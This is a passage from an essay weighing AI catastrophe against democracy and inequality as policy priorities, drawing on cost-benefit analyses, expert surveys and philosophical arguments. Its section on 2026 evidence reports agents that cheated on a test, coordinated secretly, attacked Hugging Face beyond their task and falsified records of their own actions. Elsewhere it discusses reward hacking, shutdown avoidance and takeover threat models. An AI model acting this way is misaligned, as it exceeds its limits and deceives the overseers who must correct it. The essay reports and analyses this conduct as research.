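Thorstad has shown that a high risk today doesn't by itself make reducing it astronomically valuable, but he hasn't shown that the value is low. That value depends on the chance of a very long, safe future, and informed people's estimates of that chance differ by many powers of ten. The dispute also matters for other causes, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out. Many longtermists regard AI as the leading existential risk, so doubts about that risk make work on poverty, global health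 and climate change relatively more attractive.

### A case that counts only people alive today

Preventing catastrophe could be a good use of public money even if governments gave no weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley argue this in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, using the same cost-benefit analysis that American agencies apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war as possible causes.

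Agencies put a price on safety by estimating what people will pay for a small reduction in their chance of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $7 million to save one life on average. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life.

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Cost of the proposed measures over ten years | Under $400 billion |
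| Cut in the chance of a global catastrophe that decade | 0.1 percentage points |
| Cut in each American's chance of dying, if 5 billion of 9 billion people would die | About 0.055 percentage points |
| Expected American lives saved, in a population of 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million a life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |
| Share of that value going to Americans alive in 2025 (80%) | $517 billion |

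Several of these inputs are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. Using that figure, along with the Department of Transportation's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, puts the benefits at about $8 trillion, more than twenty times the cost.

The weakest input is the cut in risk, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. Shulman and Thornley argue that in a thousand worlds like ours, the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. They take the underlying risk mostly from Ord, who gives 10% for AI over a century, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant, so a cut of 0.1 percentage points removes about a twentieth of the risk in a decade.

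Of the $319.6 billion that they itemise, at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance, and nearly $300 billion is for preventing pandemics. On their cautious figures, the AI spending would be worth its cost if it had about a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe during the decade. That low threshold makes a strong case for spending the money. But it doesn't show that AI should take priority, since a programme to protect elections might also be worth its cost.

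The calculation also counts only deaths, so it gives no value to preventing an AI takeover that leaves people alive but powerless. Ord's 10% estimate for AI covers every kind of existential catastrophe, including some that might not kill 5 billion people, so it may overstate the risk of mass death.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for AI alone. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP to deal with a roughly 0.3% risk of death. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most of the cases Jones models, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI risk, even if future generations are given no weight.

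Counting only existing people can also favour haste, because everyone alive today will otherwise die of something else. The case for caution on this view therefore depends on AI's possible benefits to those people as well as its risks. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting from this standpoint, and that giving extra weight to the worst-off favours moving sooner. A defender of the paper, in the online discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, says that this standpoint may be only one component of a more plausible ethical view. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

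Shulman and Thornley still prefer cost-benefit analysis to longtermism as a guide for governments. If losing future generations is an overwhelming loss, almost any sacrifice today is worth a tiny cut in the risk of extinction. A government that accepted this could pay scientists large salaries not to develop slightly dangerous technologies, or build isolated, self-sustaining underground colonies. To pay for this, it would raise taxes, particularly on consumption, and cut Social Security (the American public pension), many kinds of medical care, and funding for parks and the arts. Voters would not keep such a government in office, and Shulman and Thornley also see moral objections to imposing a policy that most citizens reject.

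They think little would be lost by respecting the voters. The most effective measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and later ones achieve less because earlier ones have removed part of the danger. In their example, engineered pathogens pose a 1% existential risk, and safer research would halve it, removing half a percentage point. If a monitoring network had already halved the risk, safer research would remove only a quarter of a point.

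Longtermists could still try to persuade people to pay for more. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year for the sake of future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges from which survivors might rebuild. Some people already share longtermists' concern about extinction. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when researchers prompted people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when researchers asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today's.

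### Survival as a precondition

A simpler argument, which doesn't rely on vast numbers or dollar values, is that survival should come first because people must be alive to vote, speak freely or receive a fair share of anything. Ross Mittiga makes the related argument that a government's legitimacy depends first on keeping people safe.

People must survive to have rights, but that doesn't mean any improvement in the chance of survival, however small, outweighs any loss of rights. People accept small risks of death to exercise their rights. By an estimate that Greaves and MacAskill use, driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death. A voter who drives five miles to a polling station therefore accepts a risk of about one in 100 million, which would be a mistake if survival had absolute priority over rights.

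Even a person who valued survival only as a means to having rights would refuse to trade rights for survival in many cases. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, and a new law would raise it to 90.1% while removing 5% of the value of everyone's rights. Without the law, people can expect 90% of the full value of those rights. With it, they can expect 95% of 90.1%, or about 85.6%. The law would be worth passing only if it removed less than about 0.11% of that value. If it instead raised the chance of survival from 10% to 90%, it would be worth passing even if it removed most of the value of their rights.

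The precondition argument therefore supports weighted priority, where the weight depends on how much a policy changes the chance of survival. The argument is strongest when disaster is likely and a policy would do a lot to prevent it. Similarly, a country needs working courts to have enforceable rights, but that doesn't justify suspending the right to a trial to make the courts slightly more reliable.

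### Injustice that welfare totals miss

The American philosopher John Rawls gave strict priority to liberty instead. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he proposed two principles for a just society. The first gives everyone the same extensive set of basic liberties, including the vote and freedom of speech. The second allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off and are attached to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity. The first principle has lexical priority over the second, which means a government may restrict liberty only for the sake of liberty. It may not take away some people's votes to make everyone richer, even if those people would be richer too.

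Rawls objected that utilitarianism treats society as if it were one person. Someone can sensibly accept a painful operation to be healthier later, because the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. But when a government jails a dissident to make millions of others slightly safer, the dissident is harmed and only the others benefit. Even a correct total of everyone's welfare leaves out the fact that the government has wronged the dissident.

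The longtermist argument allows for this objection. In the version by Greaves and MacAskill that Thorstad quotes, people ought to choose a near-best option only when there are "no serious side-constraints", meaning limits on what anyone may do to others even for a good end. Jailing a dissident or cancelling an election would break such a limit, so this version doesn't justify either.

Rawls's priority of liberty mainly restricts governments. It leaves donors largely free to move money from election monitoring to AI safety, because nobody usually has a right to a particular donation. It also protects votes and free speech more strictly than anyone's share of wealth. A ranking that places AI catastrophe above "democracy and distribution" misses this difference, because it treats democracy and distribution as equals.

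Rawls also did not make liberty absolute. He gave it strict priority only in societies where conditions are good enough for people to exercise their liberties. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he allowed that meeting people's basic needs might come first, so far as they need this to understand and use their rights. He also accepted limits on liberty to protect public order, provided that the government reasonably expected damage, based on evidence and reasoning that everyone could accept. A well-supported warning that AI was about to disable the courts and the electricity grid might meet that condition, but a longtermist calculation that depends on one contested guess about the next million years would not.

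Rawls thought that each generation has a duty to preserve just institutions for the next. This gives people who care about justice a reason to prevent collapse that doesn't depend on how many people would live in the future.

### Unequal ownership when everyone is rich

AI might make everyone rich but leave a few people owning almost everything. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers an argument that this outcome could last forever. If AI does all the work, including founding companies, nobody can move up the wealth ranking by working. If everyone also has equally good AI investment advice, all fortunes grow at the same rate. After a thousandfold increase, $10,000 would become $10 million and $1 billion would become $1 trillion, but people who started with nothing would still have nothing.

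The case for caring less about such a gap is that poverty harms people mostly through what they lack. Hunger, untreated illness and insecure housing could disappear while the gap remained. A 1% tax on an economy a hundred times the size of today's would raise as much as the whole world now produces, roughly $12,000 a year per person. If everyone could live well and expect to keep doing so, it might matter little to them that someone else owned a distant planet. The essay also notes that AI might kill everyone, which some would consider "a deeper problem than wealth inequality", and calls it surprising that so few people do.

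The gap might not last, either. According to the essay, governments would be fairly likely to step in, since voters who oppose wealth taxes today might feel differently about taxing plutocrats who were immortal and did not work. Ordinary people could also become rich by saving. If investments grew a thousandfold in a year, someone who saved half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million the next year. The widest gap might then be between older and younger generations.

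But the comfortable version depends on people being able to rely on their share, and Carvalho warns that owners who no longer needed workers would have less reason to provide one. They could also use their fortunes to influence the governments that might tax them. Rawls saw this danger. His rule on economic inequality alone would permit a trillionaire whose wealth helped the poorest, but his first principle also requires political liberties to have roughly equal worth for rich and poor. A fortune that could buy a legislature would violate that principle even if nobody was poor.

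People would lose social standing as well. The essay discusses an argument from another blog, No Set Gauge, which imagines a richer, more unequal and static version of Norway, with AI in place of oil. Everyone lives comfortably, but a person's importance depends on what their family did before AI arrived, much as a feudal family might owe its position to an ancestor's part in a battle. Children grow up "with social mobility extinct". Giving everyone more money would not fix this, because the complaint is about people's relative standing.

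Extreme inequality could also waste most of humanity's potential. Suppose a few people own 99% of the resources that a civilisation could ever use and do nothing of value with them. Everyone else could be rich by today's standards, but the civilisation would reach only a hundredth of its possible size. A longtermist who counts future lives in proportion to resources should regard that as 99% as bad as extinction, so longtermists have their own reason to care how resources are distributed. The amount wasted would depend on what the owners did. The essay describes a scenario in which some of them fill their part of the galaxy with descendants and treat them well. Those lives would count in the longtermist total, though nobody outside the owning families would have had a say in creating them.

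## Estimating how likely each outcome is

A terrible outcome deserves little attention if it almost certainly won't happen, so the ranking depends on probabilities as well as stakes. Many countries have lost free elections, and researchers can study how often and why. But no AI system has ever taken over the world, and no dictatorship has ever ruled all of it, so anyone estimating the chance of either has to rely on expert opinion and on arguments about how advanced AI would behave.

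### What 272 experts expected by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Sharing reasons clears up misunderstandings, and anonymity keeps the most senior expert from swaying the others. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

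For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations take no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

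| Risk | Experts | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| AI misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

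"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own aims. "Power centralization" means AI concentrates power and resources in a few hands and its benefits are unfairly shared. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or states race to build AI and release unsafe systems as a result. The experts rated inequality and unemployment separately, and also gave them an 11% chance of causing catastrophic harm with mitigations in place. They gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance.

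The gaps at the top of the table are too small to support a ranking. The intervals show roughly how much each average might have varied if Saeri and colleagues had consulted a different sample of similar experts, and those for dangerous capabilities and power centralization mostly overlap. A rough calculation that treats the two groups of experts as separate suggests that dangerous capabilities could be anywhere from 11 points ahead of power centralization to 4 points behind it. The overlap doesn't prove that the two risks are equally likely.

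The ranking also depends on the question asked. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5% included power centralization and 21.6% included dangerous capabilities. The choice of category to represent an AI takeover matters too. Misalignment is a closer match than dangerous capabilities, which include people misusing AI, and its figures are slightly lower than those for power centralization.

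### What the experts counted as catastrophic

Saeri and colleagues put ten kinds of harm on one scale. A harm was catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost at least $100 billion, or amounted to "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". Lock-in is a state that is very hard or impossible to reverse. This top level of the scale includes both human extinction and a loss of $100 billion, which is about a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. Two experts could therefore both give dangerous capabilities a 20% chance of catastrophe, with one thinking of expensive cyberattacks and the other of extinction.

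Most democratic decline falls below "catastrophic" on the survey's scale. The breakdown of democratic institutions followed by an authoritarian takeover counts as "severe", and systematic voter suppression counts as "substantial". An expert who felt sure that AI would help autocrats seize power in several countries could therefore have assigned no probability to "catastrophic". This means the survey doesn't show whether extinction is more or less likely than democratic decline. Its figures also can't be compared with Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, which was for the death of everyone.

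Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the top level may be worse for some kinds of harm than for others. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. If so, one risk could matter far more than another with the same chance of "catastrophe".

The percentages may also be too high. The experts were specialists in AI risk rather than people with a record of accurate forecasts, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Some of the experts had volunteered for the survey, perhaps because they were already worried. Forecasting tournaments have produced lower estimates, from 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but they defined a catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths, so much of the difference could come from the definition.

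Averages can also hide sharp disagreement. A panel's average is 20% if every member says 20%, or if a fifth say 100% and the rest say 0%. The experts in this survey disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, particularly from misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization, where they had no historical record to draw on.

The survey supports the more modest claim that many informed people think AI could do very serious harm within five years, and that they take concentrated power about as seriously as dangerous AI systems. On these figures, anyone who ranks AI catastrophe far above the political risks would have to show that it is much worse, because the experts did not think it was much more likely.

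### Two smaller surveys

Concentrated power also ranked high among concerns in a European survey. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila et al., 2025) surveyed 29 policymakers, academics and other specialists over two rounds in mid-2024, using a "policy Delphi", a method designed to bring out disagreements about policy rather than produce a consensus. Asked about risks to democratic societies, 55% were especially concerned about concentration of power, 46% about disinformation and 32% about economic disruption. Only 18% expected AI's risks to society to be extreme within two decades, and several said they worried more about nearer-term harms than about extinction.

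This is weak support for putting democracy first. Only 22 people answered the first round, so 55% is about 12 people and 18% is about four. The question on concentrated power was specifically about democratic societies, which made political answers more likely. Respondents also answered two years before the events of 2026.

William MacAskill, one of the philosophers behind the longtermist argument, asked attendees of a summit on existential security to rank nine problems by priority. He combined the rankings with a Borda count, which gives a problem more points the higher each person ranks it. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first and misaligned, power-seeking AI second. This is striking because people at such a summit might have been expected to put misaligned AI first.

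But only 16 people replied, and MacAskill warned that they were probably not typical. Even in a random sample, if 10 of 16 people favoured one option, the share of the wider group who agreed could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 85%. The survey also asked where to assign a highly capable person, which is a question about priority at the margin, not about which disaster is more likely.

### Whether advanced AI would try to take control

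Surveys record what experts believe, but not whether they have good reasons. Arguments about the risk of an AI takeover usually consist of a chain of claims. In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version, people will be able to build powerful AI agents by 2070 and will have strong incentives to do so, but aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. The remaining claims are that some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people, that this will end with all of humanity disempowered, and that this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

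The conclusion needs all six of these claims to hold, so modest doubts about each add up. If every claim had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of catastrophe would be about 26%. If every claim had a 50% chance, it would be under 2%. (These figures are arbitrary, but they show how two reasonable-sounding people can end up far apart.)

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad disputes the claim about seeking power. He accepts that power would help an AI achieve many different goals. But money would help most people achieve their goals too, and few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. To predict an AI takeover, the argument needs a much stronger claim, which Thorstad calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", that many kinds of intelligent agent would probably pursue something so far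 that success would permanently disempower humanity.

One argument for this stronger claim is based on the mistakes developers make when they train AI. In one experiment, an agent earned rewards for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, then began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. If developers made similar mistakes with a superintelligent system, the results could be terrible.

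Thorstad replies that such examples often involve very simple systems. Modern language models understand a great deal about what people want. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its search for a cancer cure, and it refused on moral grounds. This is some evidence that the model understood the problem, but much weaker evidence about how a model would behave while trying to complete a difficult task, since a system can recognise that something is wrong and do it anyway.

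Other researchers have tried to prove that AI would tend to seek power. Thorstad examines a well-known result from 2021 by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who define the power an agent has in a situation *s* as:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from *s*. R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and the formula subtracts it because power concerns the future. E means the average over the different rewards the agent might have, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent cares about later rewards. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

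Turner and colleagues prove that situations with more options tend to give an agent more power. Suppose a very patient agent can either switch off permanently or enter a room with three other states, any of which it can stay in. If the four states all have different rewards, the agent does better by staying on in three quarters of the possible ways to assign those rewards. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would also gather resources at the expense of others.

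Thorstad objects that an agent could avoid being switched off without disempowering humanity. He also thinks developers might easily fix the problem by replacing the "off" state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep and from which it can't return. Dreamland would offer more options than staying out of it, so if most agents go where they have more options, most should enter it. A sensible agent might not care how many ways there are to count sheep, but then counting options is also a poor guide to whether it would avoid being switched off.

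His most persuasive objection is that training doesn't assign goals at random. Someone who helps an old lady across the road didn't necessarily come close to robbing her, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her and randomly shuffling their values might have made them a robber. Similarly, we can't infer much about the goals careful training would give an AI from the number of dangerous goals it could have.

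These objections show that nobody has proved that advanced AI would try to take over, but a takeover could still be likely. Developers try to give AI systems good goals but sometimes fail, and only evidence about real systems can show how often and how badly.

### Testing the sceptics against the evidence from 2026

El Louadi argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (30 November 2025) that the evidence firmly favoured the sceptics. According to the paper, nobody had observed sustained self-improvement by AI, independent strategic awareness, or dangerous misalignment that resisted correction. Experiments in self-improvement had produced modest gains that levelled off after a cycle or two, and human researchers had devised every major advance in how models are built.

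El Louadi also pointed to rising costs. Annual spending on research and development grew from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Gains on any test must shrink as scores approach 100%, so this comparison is weaker evidence of diminishing returns than it seems.

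The paper's central distinction is between observable risks, such as job losses and concentrated power, and speculative ones, such as misaligned superintelligence. The evidence for concentrated power is that four firms control 90% of computing power for AI. Some concentration is therefore certain, but we can't tell from this figure how likely it is that a handful of people will end up making all the important decisions. That outcome would be an extreme version of a present trend, so predicting it is a forecast, just as predicting misaligned superintelligence is.

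A year later, El Louadi's claim about self-improvement needs revising. The main new evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on performance, computing power and staffing.

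According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that, on well-specified tasks (those with clear answers), Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is based on an index that combines scores on many tests, and it gives a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

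The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the tests, and including models from other developers gives 1.4 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

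Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also disclosed that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

AI now helps human researchers build better AI, which El Louadi's account did not anticipate, but it does not yet redesign itself without them. Faster progress also does not mean that AI will seek power. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, although it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

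Acceleration also makes both kinds of disaster more likely, so it is of limited use in ranking them. Developers have less time to find and fix dangerous behaviour, and voters and legislators have less time to respond if one company pulls ahead.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 provides more direct evidence about how AI agents behave. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test their hacking skills, each supposedly isolated from the others. The test's designers had unintentionally made some of the tasks impossible. While looking for a way to cheat, agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another.

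About 1,200 agents joined the resulting message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up work, and some risked their own scores to gather information for the group. Around 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test was scored. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and investigators found successful, small-scale falsification in about 7% of the records they evaluated.

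This incident makes it hard to maintain El Louadi's claim that nobody had seen strategic awareness. The agents reasoned about how people would judge them, cooperated without permission and tried to hide what they had done. The incident also weakens Thorstad's argument from GPT-4o's sensible answer, because these agents knew they were exceeding their task and carried on.

The incident shows that agents will sometimes do serious, unauthorised harm for a trivial goal, but it is not evidence for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the investigation suggests that they were trying to rule anyone. Activity on the board fell after many of their runs ended. The dispute is over whether more capable agents with larger goals would go much further.

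The investigation also had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, gave a more alarming personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, where she called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last.

### Which premises divide people

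People can look at the same events and reach opposite conclusions about AI. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines where those people's reasoning diverges. The researchers used several language models to analyse 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which has featured many prominent AI researchers and critics. The models broke each guest's argument into premises, including unstated ones, and sorted them by type.

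The researchers then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones, including arguments from speakers who had never met. In 82% of more than 9,000 pairs, the conclusions contradicted each other. The researchers used the models to look in each of these contradictory pairs for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else.

| Type of premise | Example of a disagreement | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often such premises appear |
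|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Whether many good AI systems could contain a bad one | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | Whether superintelligence will arrive gradually | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present or past fact | Whether earlier technologies are a useful precedent | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value | Whether an outcome is desirable | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The AI scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, leaving time to develop countermeasures, and thinks good AI systems will help defend people against bad ones. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep modifying themselves until nobody can guarantee their safety, and thinks people won't get a second chance if control fails.

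The evidence from 2026 on their premises is mixed. If Anthropic's models really are improving twice as fast as before, LeCun has less reason to expect safeguards to keep pace. But people recovered from the Hugging Face attack, which means they had a second chance after that failure. Yampolskiy could fairly answer that the agents involved were far from superintelligent.

Disagreements about jobs followed a similar pattern. Forecasts accounted for 47.8% of the root disagreements, causal premises for 37.8% and values for only 6.7%. Guests mostly disagreed about whether AI would create enough new work to replace what it destroyed, as earlier technologies had done. The chance of a severe rise in inequality depends partly on whether it does.

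Podcast guests are an unusual group, and people often leave their values unstated. Koçak and colleagues inferred more than 40% of the value premises from the rest of the argument, so they may have missed some conflicts. But they point out that an earlier project, in which opposing experts argued for months, also found that the experts disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts.

The guests disagreed about whether AI is dangerous, and better evidence could therefore narrow the dispute over how likely an AI catastrophe is. It may do less to settle whether preventing one should take priority over democracy and wealth distribution. Two people who assign the same probabilities to extinction and dictatorship could still disagree about how much democracy it is worth giving up to make extinction less likely.

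## Judging which problem can wait

The urgency of a problem depends on how much more the same effort would achieve now than later. A problem can be terrible, likely and close at hand without being urgent. An incurable disease is an example if treatment would do no more good today than next year. A distant problem can also be urgent. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2060, governments might have to launch a deflection mission within a few years, because a small push works only if it comes long before the impact.

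### An illustrative case

Suppose a government has one team of experts, which can work on one problem now and the other in three years. Problem A is a 10% chance of losing 100 units of whatever the government values. Problem B is a certain loss of 20 units.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss if nobody acts | 10 | 20 |
| Expected saving if work starts now | 5 | 10 |
| Expected saving if work starts in three years | 2 | 9 |
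| Cost of waiting | 3 | 1 |

Work on A cuts the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points if it starts now, but by only 2 if it starts in three years. Each point reduces the expected loss by one unit. Work on B saves 10 units if it starts now and 9 if it starts in three years. The team should start with A, even though B has the larger expected loss and work on B saves twice as much today. Taking A first saves 5 + 9 = 14 units in total, while taking B first saves 10 + 2 = 12.

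Now suppose that B will be nearly irreparable in three years, so the team could then recover only 4 units. Waiting on B now loses 6 units. Starting with B still saves 12 units, but starting with A now saves only 9, so the team should now start with B instead, even though A is as bad and as likely as before.

The comparison assumes that the team eventually reaches the second problem. If it will only ever work on one, it should choose B in both versions, because 10 is more than 5.

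### Whether people can repair democracy later

The usual argument for putting AI catastrophe ahead of democracy and the distribution of wealth is that damage to the latter two can be repaired. A country that loses free elections can win them back, and a government that lets a few people grow very rich can tax them later, but nobody can repair anything after human extinction. Chile recovered its democracy when an elected president took office in 1990, nearly seventeen years after the coup, though this came too late for the people the dictatorship had killed.

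This argument is strongest for permanent catastrophes. If AI caused a collapse but people could rebuild within twenty years, both problems would be repairable, and someone would have to estimate which would worsen more with delay.

A more serious difficulty is that AI might remove the means of repairing society. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies have turned within a few years to seizing property, revoking rights and committing genocide. But all of them still relied on people, which gave people some influence and meant that a system that failed to meet basic human needs would eventually collapse.

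A general strike works because trains and power stations stop when their staff stay at home. If machines ran them, a strike would not stop them. As 80,000 Hours points out, people living under an AI-powered regime might therefore have less power to overturn it than disenfranchised groups had in the past. Refusing to pay taxes would also put little pressure on a government that got its revenue from AI companies, and votes would count for less.

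*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) makes a similar point about wages. It treats artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, as capital that needs no pay and never bargains collectively. Its proposed remedies include a universal basic income, progressive taxes on AGI capital and cooperative ownership of AGI. All of these require someone with enough power to make the owners share, so they are probably easier to secure while the owners still need workers.

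According to *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026), societies have long managed the tension between inequality and social stability by postponing it or adjusting gradually, and AGI threatens to remove that room for error. The paper also suggests that AGI could reduce inequality by bringing more people and organisations up to the level of the leaders. If so, waiting might make the problem smaller.

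The order flips only if repair becomes much harder during the delay, which depends heavily on how soon AI can replace human labour. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047. When asked about all human occupations, they gave a date of 2116. The 69-year gap between answers to such similar questions suggests that neither date is reliable, and both estimates predate the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic. A three-year delay may do little harm if workers keep their bargaining power until the 2040s, but it could be ruinous if they lose most of it by 2030.

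Some measures on democracy and distribution are also more urgent than others. A rule that military AI systems must obey the law instead of the president is most valuable if adopted before the army has such systems. A government can raise inheritance tax in almost any year, as long as it can still make rich people pay. Someone could therefore put the military rule ahead of much AI safety work and let the tax increase wait.

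### Permanent outcomes and effects that wash out

Longtermists disagree about whether political outcomes can be permanent. Hutchinson (2026) raised the question in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, who look for ways to do the most good. Over the previous few years, she had noticed longtermists shifting their focus from extinction to risks such as extreme power concentration.

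The shift puzzled her because extinction seemed clearly permanent, while the effects of most actions "wash out" as later events overtake them, often within years and especially over centuries. If political damage washes out in this way, dealing with it can wait in a way that preventing extinction cannot, at least from the standpoint of the far future.

Hutchinson saw some good reasons for the shift. AI systems understood people better than many had expected. AI was also advancing at a pace that gave ambitious people time to plan how to control it but might not give governments time to respond. And the American federal government seemed to respect the separation of powers less than before. But she suspected that some of the reasons were social. Political division in the United States made democracy feel more urgent, and worries about concentrated power were easier to share with people who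 did not care about the distant future.

William MacAskill replied the next day that an AI takeover is not like extinction. He expects the human species to survive in most futures in which AI disempowers humanity, and he thinks AI would go on to settle space in essentially all of those futures. In his view, "AI safety is about who we want to guide the future", since there would be a long future either way.

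He thought there was less than a 1% chance that an event by 2100 would stop life from Earth ever spreading to the stars. He thought there was more than a 50% chance of an event that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation, but a lower chance of one whose effects people could predict.

MacAskill had already explained the consequence in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Someone who thinks it is hopeless to predict whether one civilisation's distant future would be better than another's can still want to prevent extinction, because some civilisation seems better than none. But they have no long-term reason to prevent an AI takeover, which would replace one civilisation with another, unless they judge that a future guided by AI would be worse. If they make that judgement, they can hardly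 refuse to consider whether a future dominated by the United States would be better or worse than one dominated by China.

MacAskill doubts that even extinction is as special as it seems. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If all life on Earth died, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. These are guesses about events that could be hundreds of millions of years away, so they shouldn't carry much weight.

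Other forum users asked why a hostile AI would leave anyone alive. MacAskill answered that present civilisation needs only about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so it would be enough if the AI had even a very slight preference for keeping some people alive. He estimated that humanity, if disempowered, would have perhaps an 80% or greater chance of surviving past 2100.

However, humanity could survive even if billions of people died. Another user, Linch, thought a takeover would probably kill either fewer than 5% of people or more than 95%. MacAskill's reply is therefore aimed at longtermists. For anyone who cares mainly about people alive today, a takeover that killed 95% of them would be irreparable, whoever guided the future afterwards.

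### How a political outcome could become permanent

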